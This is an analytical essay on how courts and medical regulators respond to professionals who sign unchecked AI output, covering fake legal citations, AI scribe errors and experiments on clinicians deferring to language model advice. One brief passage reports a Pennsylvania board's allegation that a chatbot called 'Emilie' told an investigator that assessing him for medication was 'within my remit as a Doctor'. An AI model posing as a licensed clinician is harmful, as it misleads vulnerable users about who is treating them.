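In Mississippi, neither side noticed the other's fake cases before Aycock did. Courts increasingly expect lawyers to catch fake cases in their opponents' filings, according to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*. In the September 2025 case *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations. It also found the appeal frivolous, which could have entitled the other side to its legal fees, but it refused to award them because the opposing lawyers had not reported the fake citations and appeared to have learned of them only from the court's order.

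Two months later, in *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations. The court did not sanction him, because he had not cited any fake cases himself.

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. Rule 11 covers people who present a filing to the court, and the ABA's model rule on candour covers a lawyer's own false statements and evidence the lawyer knows to be false. Neither rule obviously requires a lawyer to check an opponent's work. But Wilkinson accepts that a court disappointed by a lawyer's lack of diligence may refuse the relief the lawyer wants.

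The Minnesota court answered that lawyers must respond to each other's arguments, which includes a basic check of the cases cited. It added that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense". This is persuasive as a description of competent work, since a lawyer can hardly rebut a case without reading it. It is a weaker basis for punishment, and in *Noland* and *Nuvola* the courts only withheld money or criticised the lawyer. Those two cases suggest that courts have not moved far toward punishing lawyers who fail to check an opponent's citations so far.

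Lawyers lose this protection if they repeat a fake citation. In a California dispute over custody of a dog, one side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer replied without noticing that they were fake, then drafted a proposed order that cited them as real, and the trial judge adopted it. When the second lawyer's client appealed, the appeals court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on fake cases, but held in March 2026 that the client had forfeited the point because his own lawyer had submitted the citations.

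Checking an opponent's work also costs money, which the innocent client pays at first. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, finds that lawyers who expose fake citations may recover their fees, while those who only comment on errors someone else has already identified may not. That gives opponents a reason to check early. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case, the defendants identified fabricated material five days after the plaintiffs filed it. But repayment is unreliable. In a Kansas case, Overstock's lawyers did the checking but received none of the $12,000 in fines, because a judge who acts on their own initiative under Rule 11 cannot award legal fees.

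### Errors in judges' own rulings

The California trial judge took the fake cases from a lawyer's draft. In two federal cases, the errors came from the judges' own staff. In one, a New Jersey judge had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix. *Fake Quotes and Factual Errors* (2025) describes a letter in which a lawyer in the case pointed out that the judge's opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. The lawyer said his client was not asking the judge to reconsider. The judge withdrew the opinion on 23 July 2025, stating that it had been entered in error.

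The same month, a federal judge in Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools. The original order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released in October 2025. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against his chambers' policy. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. He said the court had published an early draft before his staff finished their usual checks.

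The supervising lawyers in Kansas and New York gave similar explanations, also pointing to rules against AI and to someone else's unauthorised use of it. Robinson fined the lead attorney $3,000 despite his firm's ban and ordered him to file new procedures with the court. Neals put his chambers' unwritten policy into writing and Wingate tightened his review process, but neither judge paid a fine.

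Rule 11 applies to lawyers and parties, so a judge cannot be fined under it. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980. The chief judge of the regional circuit reviews the complaint and can close it if the accused judge has already taken suitable corrective action. For more serious misconduct, a council of judges can reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases. Only Congress can remove a federal judge, through impeachment. State judges answer to separate conduct commissions, whose powers vary.

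The misconduct law excludes complaints about whether a decision was correct, for good reasons. A judge who could be fined for an error might favour whichever party seemed most likely to complain, and a losing party can usually appeal. But publishing a ruling without checking its sources is a failure of process, much like signing a brief unread, and a reviewer can examine it without second-guessing the result. Appeals are also a poor check on this kind of failure, because they cost the parties money and depend on a lawyer being willing to tell a judge who is still deciding the case that the opinion contains invented quotations.

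## Why has medicine disciplined so few clinicians over AI?

American judges have dealt with hundreds of lawyers over fake citations, but medical regulators have received only a handful of complaints about clinicians' use of AI. This seems to be mainly because errors in medical records are much harder to find and prove than fake cases in court filings. Doctors also have no equivalent of the judge, who reads a lawyer's work and can punish the lawyer immediately.

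### Complaints to regulators

The General Medical Council received eight complaints in 2025 alleging inappropriate use of AI, each about a different doctor. It received six more, about five doctors, in the first half of 2026. The Nursing and Midwifery Council, which regulates British nurses and midwives, received four in 2025 and one more by early July 2026. These figures come from the charity Patient Safety Learning's (2026) summary of *First complaints made over clinician use of AI*, a report in HSJ, a magazine for health service managers.

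By July 2026 the GMC had closed six of the eight complaints from 2025 at triage, where staff decide whether a concern is serious enough to investigate. It investigated the other two, and one of those investigations was still open. The nursing regulator had opened one full investigation.

AI complaints are a tiny part of the GMC's work, making up about one in 1,700 of the 13,465 concerns it triaged in 2025. The GMC closed 12,146 (90%) of all concerns at that stage. Independent tribunals heard 160 cases that year, striking 48 doctors off the register and suspending 68. More than 90% of the tribunal cases involved criminal convictions, misconduct such as dishonesty or sexual misconduct, or both.

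We therefore shouldn't conclude much from the lack of a tribunal case about AI. There was roughly one tribunal for every 84 concerns, so 14 AI complaints would probably have produced none even if the GMC treated them like any others. Carelessness with a chatbot is also very different from the conduct that usually brings a doctor before a tribunal, whereas a court can fine a lawyer for one careless brief.

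The count includes only complaints in which someone alleged that AI played a part. A patient who finds a wrong diagnosis in their record may not know that software drafted the entry, and the GMC would then have no reason to count the complaint. But some of the recorded complaints may concern AI that isn't a language model.

In the United States, there is no well-known case of a medical board disciplining a clinician for relying on a language model. The boards' most visible actions have concerned the AI systems themselves. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah's board opposed Doctronic's pilot and wanted people with medical backgrounds to review all such proposals before launch. Pennsylvania's Board of Medicine alleges that a chatbot called Emilie practised medicine unlawfully. Health Law Advisor's *"Emilie" Is Not a Psychiatrist*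 recounts that a state investigator told the chatbot he felt sad and empty, then asked whether it could assess him for medication. It allegedly replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

It is unclear whether Canadian or Australian tribunals have decided any cases about clinicians' use of AI. Medicine has no well-known counterpart to Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions, so a disciplinary order could easily escape wider notice.

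### The Australian trainee who used ChatGPT

Employers sometimes act without a regulator becoming involved. In *Registrar nearly loses trainee position over use of AI*, Baird describes a trainee GP in Australia who nearly lost their post a few weeks before their final exams. Baird works for Avant, the medical defence organisation that helped the trainee.

The trainee knew that some colleagues used an AI scribe and started using it too, without checking whether the practice had approved it. The trainee also used ChatGPT to polish draft referral letters, which contained patients' personal information. The practice found out only after the trainee uploaded a letter to the wrong patient's record and asked the manager how to correct the mistake.

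The practice investigated and initially concluded that the trainee had breached privacy and confidentiality by entering identifiable details into uncontrolled tools. Its policy banned all AI tools, including scribes, but the ban appeared in the minutes of a meeting about a possible trial. Managers had circulated the minutes and thought everyone should have known about the ban, but they later acknowledged that nobody had told the trainee or the other doctors directly. The practice eventually accepted a statement of mitigating circumstances. It now allows specific scribes and explains its policy to doctors when they join.

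The allegations concerned privacy and permission. Baird mentions no medical error in the letters, and the misfiling was the trainee's own mistake. An employer can fairly easily establish that a doctor used a forbidden tool, but it is much harder to establish whether the doctor judged what the tool wrote. The case also depended on the trainee's honesty, since someone who quietly moved the letter to the right record might never have been investigated. Dismissing the trainee would therefore have taught the practice's other doctors to keep quiet.

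### The first negligence claims against the NHS

The NHS has received its first clinical negligence claims related to AI, according to a one-line notice in HSJ's *All General Medical Council (GMC) articles*. The notice does not give the number of claims or describe what allegedly went wrong, and the claims could involve scan-reading software rather than language models. They are probably a very small share of the total. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, counts 15,236 new clinical claims for the year in its *Annual report and accounts 2025/26*.

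In its guidance on AI, NHS Resolution says that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care when clinicians use AI. It expects patients to sue the NHS organisation that treated them far more often than the company that made the tool. Its schemes also cover staff who use an unapproved tool to treat NHS patients as part of their job, but the schemes do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. A successful claim might therefore cost the clinician nothing, and any personal consequences would have to come from the employer or the regulator. NHS Resolution has asked organisations to report potential AI claims early, which should eventually improve the record of such claims.

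### Why errors in medical records stay hidden

A lawyer's fake citation and a false statement in a clinical note can both come from someone signing a model's draft without checking it, but the consequences are very different.

| | Fake case in a court filing | False statement in a clinical note |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads it | The opponent, the judge and often the public | Other clinicians, and sometimes the patient |
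| Who gains by finding the error | The opponent, who may win the point and recover legal fees | The patient, who may have no reason to look |
| How to prove it | Search for the case in a legal database | Compare the note with a recording, other records or people's memories |
| Whether it must cause harm | No, because the false filing is itself the breach | No for discipline, but yes for a negligence claim |

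The regulator is unlikely to hear about the scribe's error in writing "Continue tacrolimus" after the doctor had decided to stop the drug. If the patient remembers the doctor's instruction and stops taking it, the note does no immediate harm and nobody has much reason to complain. If another clinician renews the prescription and the side effects get worse, the doctors may blame the drug or the underlying disease without asking why the patient was still on tacrolimus. If somebody does ask, the patient's memory will contradict a signed note, and without a recording, an investigator may struggle to decide which is right.

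*Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) likewise warns that scribes' mistakes are hard to detect and could lead to medical errors and lawsuits. People who search for errors do find them. Doctors Manitoba describes a physician at University Health Network, a Canadian hospital group, who reviewed records and found details that nobody had discussed during the visit. In another reported case, the software inserted a symptom the patient had denied having. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found scribes making these mistakes. Busy clinicians rarely have time to reconstruct a colleague's consultation in this way.

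The figures for British regulators fit this explanation. The solicitors' regulator received 42 AI-related reports in a year, several times the GMC's rate, although it oversees a much smaller profession. Some of the reports came from senior judges, and no comparable official reads doctors' notes.

Lawyers also do a lot of work that no opponent reads. A client who receives a letter of advice based on an invented case may follow it, and an error in a will might not emerge until the client has died. Charlotin's database contains only decisions by courts and tribunals, so it can't be used to measure how often such errors occur. If detectability is the main cause of the gap between the professions, lawyers' private advice should lead to about as few AI cases as doctors' notes do, but nobody seems to have collected the data to test this.

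### Less misuse, slow procedures or a preference for guidance

Doctors may also misuse AI less often than lawyers do. A doctor reviewing an AI scribe's note was at the appointment and can correct the note from memory, whereas a lawyer who cites an invented case has never read it. The GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* describes interviews in which doctors who used tools such as ChatGPT said they knew not to enter confidential information. Some doctors said they spent extra time checking results from diagnostic systems they did not trust. But they were describing their own habits to researchers commissioned by their regulator, so they had a reason to sound careful.

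Good habits also can't explain the whole gap, because too many doctors use AI. More than one in four British GPs use it at work, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*. The article quotes a research director at the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, who calls the available tools a "wild west". In Manitoba, about 20% of physicians routinely use AI scribes, up from 6% two years earlier. If only one in ten of Britain's 410,566 registered doctors had used AI in 2025, the eight complaints would be about one for every 5,000 users. The errors that Healthwatch found suggest that mistakes are much more common than that.

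Slow procedures explain the lack of decisions better than the lack of complaints. In *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026), the UK government argues that outdated regulation makes it difficult for the GMC and the nursing regulator to protect the public quickly. But the GMC counts complaints when they arrive, before its procedures can delay them. Legal discipline can be slow too. The Cleveland lawyer whom a federal judge penalised in 2025 did not lose her licence until November 2026. Judges imposed most of the penalties that make law look strict. They referred people for discipline in only about 3% of the American cases from early 2026, although those cases include people without lawyers.

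Harm can take longer to emerge than any disciplinary procedure takes to complete. NHS Resolution partly attributes a recent rise in claims to the lag between incidents and claims, according to Healthcare Management's *Medical negligence claim costs rise to 'staggering' £3.24bn*. It also warns in its AI guidance that harm from some devices might not become clear for several years. Some errors in the notes doctors are signing now may therefore not lead to complaints until around the end of the decade. The GMC's figures for early 2026 are running ahead of 2025, but they are too small to establish a trend.

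Regulators might also prefer to publish guidance rather than punish people for misusing a new technology. Patient Safety Learning reports that the GMC issued guidance in response to the complaints. But the GMC also investigated two of the eight complaints from 2025 (25%), while only about 10% of all concerns got past triage that year. Two cases are too few to show that the GMC treats AI complaints more severely than others, but they give no sign that it takes them less seriously.

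British regulators have not produced much guidance either. In an April 2026 workshop report, the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health regulators, found that guidance for people using AI in health and social care was limited and mostly aimed at a few disciplines. The government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), so more rules may follow.

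### What regulators now require of clinicians

Medical regulators agree that the clinician remains responsible, but some give more detail than others about what that involves. The GMC says its existing professional standards still apply when doctors use AI. An organisation, rather than the doctor, would be accountable for some failures, such as an AI tool sharing data inappropriately through electronic patient records.

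Doctors Manitoba, the physicians' association, explains that under the provincial regulator's standards, physicians are responsible for the accuracy of their documentation whether they, an AI scribe or a human assistant wrote the first draft. The Oregon Medical Board, in *Artificial Augmented Intelligence*, also expects clinicians to understand AI well enough to assess the quality of its output, regardless of who introduced the tool into the practice, so a doctor there could not excuse an error by saying the hospital chose the software.

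New Zealand's guidance, which took effect in March 2026, is more detailed. The Medical Council of New Zealand tells doctors to use AI only in areas where they are competent and can interpret its output for the individual patient. They should know which of their tools involve AI, something many of the doctors in the GMC's interviews were unsure about. If an employer or professional body has not approved a tool, the doctor must take reasonable steps to make sure it is safe and suitable. Doctors also may not use an avatar or chatbot to impersonate themselves, because their registration cannot be transferred to an AI system.

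New Zealand doctors should check the accuracy of a model's output "as far as is reasonably practicable" and confirm that it suits the patient before using it or putting it in a record. This is more realistic than expecting a doctor with a full clinic to verify every word, but it may be hard to enforce. A doctor who skimmed 30 notes at the end of the day could argue that nothing more was practicable, while a patient could reply that the doctor should have seen fewer people or stopped using the AI scribe. Manitoba's rule makes physicians responsible for the accuracy of the note however much time they had, which leaves less room for the doctor's argument.

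New Zealand doctors should record when AI influenced a clinical decision. They should give their reasons if they use AI in an unusual way, or if rejecting its recommendation has significant implications for the patient. NHS Resolution similarly advises English health organisations to record how clinicians considered AI output and which version of a tool they were using. With these records, someone investigating an injury years later could see that a model was involved and ask what the doctor did with its advice. But a doctor who adopted the model's suggestion without thinking about it may not notice its influence, and so may record nothing.

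## How often do experts catch a model's errors?

Medical records rarely show which of a model's errors a doctor caught, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers know that some of the advice is wrong. In most of these experiments, doctors do better with a model's help than without it. But they also abandon some of their correct answers, and looking at the model's sources does not reliably prevent this. There is very little comparable evidence about lawyers.

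### Automation bias before language models

Automation bias produces errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A doctor makes an error of omission, for example, by signing an AI scribe's note without noticing that it leaves out a drug allergy. Most experiments measure errors of commission, probably because it is easy to plant a wrong answer and count how many people adopt it. Much less is known about errors of omission, although they may be harder to catch because nothing on the page alerts the reviewer to a missing allergy or precedent.

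*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarises two reviews of software that advises clinicians on matters such as heart traces and drug doses. In the 2012 review, clinicians replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one after bad advice in 6% to 11% of cases. The 2017 review found that wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely.

Some experiments found much larger effects. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions said to come from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings by inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%. The share for very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

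Other researchers found no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in. When experts did tasks that resembled their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. These results gave reason to hope that licensed professionals would catch most of a language model's errors in their own field.

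### Planted errors in Pakistan

Researchers in Pakistan tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. They gave 44 physicians six short written cases and 75 minutes to diagnose them. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) alongside their usual resources, or ignore them. Half received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

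Three other physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

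These averages probably understate the effect of each error, because half the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the overall unadjusted gap of 11.6 points implies a gap of about 23 points on the other three. That figure also includes physicians who never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

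The researchers assigned the advice at random, so the errors very likely caused the lower scores. But automation bias may not explain the whole gap. Physicians in the flawed group received three wrong recommendations in place of three correct ones. Some may have rejected the bad advice and then failed to reach the right diagnosis alone. A third group working without ChatGPT would have helped separate these effects, but the trial had none. The two groups' scores also don't show how many physicians had the right diagnosis and gave it up.

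The effect may be a different size in a clinic. The physicians worked on written cases, and half of the recommendations they received contained errors, probably a far higher rate than they would see with a current model. Frequent errors might have made them suspicious, whereas a doctor who goes weeks without seeing a mistake may stop checking for errors.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

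*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring deference, because it recorded each physician's answer before and after the advice. The study, led from the German Cancer Research Center, involved 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after specialist training.

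For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physician first answered alone. The screen then showed an answer from CORA, a retrieval system built on the language model Llama-4 Scout, and the passages CORA had cited from clinical guidelines and a textbook. The physician rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The invitations did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

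Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% but did not exceed CORA's. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one got worse. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Chanda and colleagues then used two rates to measure how well the physicians chose between their own judgement and CORA's. When physicians were initially wrong and the model was right, they switched to the model's answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%), a rate called relative AI reliance. When they were initially right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%), a rate called relative self-reliance. An ideal expert would score 100% on both, while someone who always followed the model would score 100% for AI reliance and zero for self-reliance.

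The physicians therefore changed 17 correct answers to incorrect ones when CORA was wrong. Surprisingly, they must have changed the other six after CORA gave the correct answer. Whether they kept a correct answer when CORA was wrong depended heavily on whether they thought at least one cited passage supported CORA.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the model | No citation seemed to support the model |
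|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, model right: switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician first right, model wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians had good reason to take apparent support seriously. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. When a majority judged that at least one passage supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But apparent support also made the remaining errors much harder to reject. A passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct, and Chanda and colleagues found that physicians did not reliably distinguish such passages from real support.

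This is a problem for any professional duty that a person can meet by checking sources. The physicians in this study had checked the cited passages and recorded a judgement on each, which is more than most doctors could show an investigator. In 15 cases, a physician did this and still replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The English solicitors' regulator asks for authorities that are genuine, relevant and verifiable, and a real passage on the right topic could pass all three tests. Only its further requirement that the authority must advance the argument addresses this kind of error.

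Reading sources may work better when people do it more thoroughly. The researchers expected the whole session to take 20 to 30 minutes, which is less than two minutes per question. They highlighted the relevant sentences and withheld the names of the guidelines and textbook. They also asked whether each passage supported the model's answer, which may have encouraged physicians to look for agreement. A lawyer who reads a full judgment for anything the other side could use is checking more thoroughly, and this study didn't measure how well that works.

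The link between citations and deference is also only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign apparent support at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have been more likely to call a passage supportive. Difficult questions might also have led to both misleading passages and shaky first answers. The sample was small too, and the 95% confidence interval around the 8 cases in 23 runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely match the topic.

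### What the error rates count

In a pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues found a figure that seems much more reassuring. They asked 28 pathology experts, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with predictions from an image-analysis program, which was not a language model. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the level required for direct DNA sequencing.

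The experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the program's help. But in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side after a wrong prediction. Experts moved to the right side after a correct prediction 29 times. Some of these changes may not have been due to the program, because people can judge the same image differently on different days and no group repeated the task unaided.

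The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the program was right and those where the expert was wrong from the start. By the same measure, physicians in the CORA study gave up a right answer for a wrong one on CORA's advice in about 2% of decisions (17 of 736). But they did so in about 35% of the decisions where they were initially right and CORA was wrong (17 of 48).

A hospital that wants to know how often this happens across all its work needs the 2% figure. The 35% figure is more useful for judging how well physicians work as a safeguard, because a safeguard matters only when the model is wrong. A better model would reduce the 2% even if physicians became no better at spotting its mistakes.

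Rosbach and colleagues also gave the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Experts gave up correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280, but in those cases their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it. They also relied on the program more when rushed. More experienced experts relied on it less. Those who felt more confident during the assisted round relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence when signing may be weak evidence that they have checked properly.

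### The effort of correcting

A professional who rejects part of a model's draft usually has to replace it, whereas accepting it takes no further work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this extra work discourages people from objecting. The study asked 2,784 online workers, who were not experts, to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had in fact written these suggestions. Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it.

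The extra effort of having to supply a correction made workers object less often, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the other workers. In legal work, however, accepting an invented citation can lead to a sanction, while rejecting a sound one might only waste an hour.

The type of error made a much bigger difference. Workers caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, but only 31% of those they had to understand the task's rules to spot. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in an earlier survey were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they let fewer errors through. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, but with so small a bonus, this is weak evidence of how a lawyer would respond to the threat of suspension.

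### The missing experiments on lawyers

No published experiment appears to have measured how often practising lawyers catch errors in a model's work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of research on legal AI, describes studies of hallucinations in general models, errors in commercial research tools, law professors' preferences between AI and human answers, and software that checks citations. None of these measures a lawyer's review of a model's output.

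The closest experiments used students. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a randomised trial in which about 100 upper-level law students synthesised legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. According to Midwest Frontier AI, one group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and the other used it only as a final editor. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used the model early performed better later, even without it. This result is encouraging for legal education, but it doesn't show whether a lawyer would notice a false account of a real case.

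Lawyers' accounts suggest that such errors are harder to catch. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described asking the AI tools in Westlaw and Lexis questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answers sounded reasonable and cited cases, but when the defender read the cases, they often did not support the answers. If lawyers resemble Beck's online workers, they will catch most wrong names and page numbers but miss many more of the errors that can only be spotted by understanding the law. This is a guess based on a very different group, and lawyers' training should help them.

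Coming across fake citations may also make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed law students in India. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had seen none. The paper's explanation is that students learn to check after being caught out, but students who check more will also find more fakes. About 82% of the students knew that submitting an invented case could lead to contempt proceedings, while 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

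### Remedies that researchers have tested

Training is the most common recommendation, but the evidence for it is weak. The Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of training, and the model's errors still lowered their scores. The training may still have helped, because the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. A companion trial of 60 physicians, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also recruited physicians who had already received AI training.

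Another remedy is to make experts commit to an answer before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that earlier research found this reduces over-reliance. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 153 primary care physicians who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to diagnose first and others to see the AI's suggestion immediately. The order made no difference to final accuracy.

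Whether the AI went first may have affected deference, which Xu and colleagues measured by counting physicians who were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who received a written explanation from a language model, the share who deferred in this way was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. But each of the study's eight conditions had only about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to roughly four people.

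Deciding before consulting the model also doesn't guarantee that an expert will keep a correct answer. Every physician in the CORA study decided first, and they still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. But deciding first can help with accountability, because if the software saves the first answer, an investigator can see that the physician had a view before consulting the model and whether they changed it.

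Xu and colleagues also reported that wrong suggestions had little effect on physicians' accuracy, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes expertise as a "firewall". That description may be too generous, because the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, which left few correct answers for wrong suggestions to change. But medical students deferred more to the AI on the same task, which suggests that experience gives some protection.

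The physicians' accuracy improved most when they saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, and least when a language model explained the prediction in words, although this difference could have been due to chance. The written explanations did help physicians recognise when they were likely to be right. Members of the public were much easier to mislead. With a written explanation, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 13 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 21. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports a suggestion that the user instead offer a diagnosis first and the AI then point out other conditions to consider.

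*Trusting the Tool* cites research that may explain why an AI's explanations help in some cases and mislead in others. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a lawyer can follow a link to a court judgment to check that the case exists, but a doctor who wants to check a fluent paragraph about why a rash looks like Lyme disease still has to diagnose the rash.

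The most promising result comes from warning physicians about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians with AI training, who received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a score averaging the ratings of three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

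The trial cannot show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light helped more. It may also overstate how well the lights would work in practice, because the researchers planted the errors and the other models were not particularly likely to make the same ones. When errors occur naturally, models trained on much of the same text can make the same mistakes, and a physician would then see a green light beside a wrong answer.

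Automatic checks can also raise too many false alarms. In the tests in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), GPT-5 caught most of the errors planted in legal briefs. But *From Process to Evidence* notes that the detector that found the most errors flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. Newer models may be more precise, but until they are, a lawyer who keeps finding that flagged citations are correct may start to ignore the warnings, as people often do with other automated systems that raise false alarms.

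## Where does human review stop without anyone deciding that it should?

At work, reviewing a model's output competes with other tasks, and people can gradually stop doing it while every policy still names them as the reviewer. In an experiment, by contrast, researchers ask a physician to judge each answer and wait for the judgement. *From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training doctors to use AI scribes, points out that relying on human review requires reviewers to be good at it and to actually do it, and finds that the published evidence on scribes addresses neither requirement.

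### Ontario's approved AI scribes

Health-care providers in Ontario can buy AI scribes from vendors that Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, has approved. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the agency chose them after giving every bidder the same two simulated recordings of consultations and having medical professionals from two provincial health bodies assess the resulting notes.

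All 20 approved systems had made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented information, such as "no masses found", or added steps that nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

Two recordings are too few to show how often each system makes such errors in practice. The test may also have made the systems look better than they are, because vendors produced the notes offline and gave only their word that they had not edited them.

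Supply Ontario then gave the results little weight. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 available points (4%), while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). Accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could get zero for it and still reach the 371 points needed for approval. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

Giving accuracy so little weight makes sense only if doctors will catch the errors later. Under provincial guidelines, doctors were supposed to review their notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. In response to the audit, Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, told reporters that humans were still involved, according to CP24 (2026). HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* adds that he insisted the hallucinations had happened in testing, not in appointments. The errors in the audit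 did happen in testing, but the vendors whose systems made them later won approval.

In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), doctors who use scribes argued that the audit's most important finding was the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified claims. A doctor who buys an approved scribe might reasonably assume that the province has tested it properly, while the province expects the doctor to catch the scribe's mistakes. Both may then check less than either would as the only safeguard.

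The Auditor General recommended that scribes require users to confirm that they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario agreed to study whether this was feasible but rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. A confirmation box would remind doctors of their duty, but they could tick it as quickly as they now sign notes.

### How closely doctors read their notes

The best data on editing come from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) that physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. In the median note, they changed 9% of the words.

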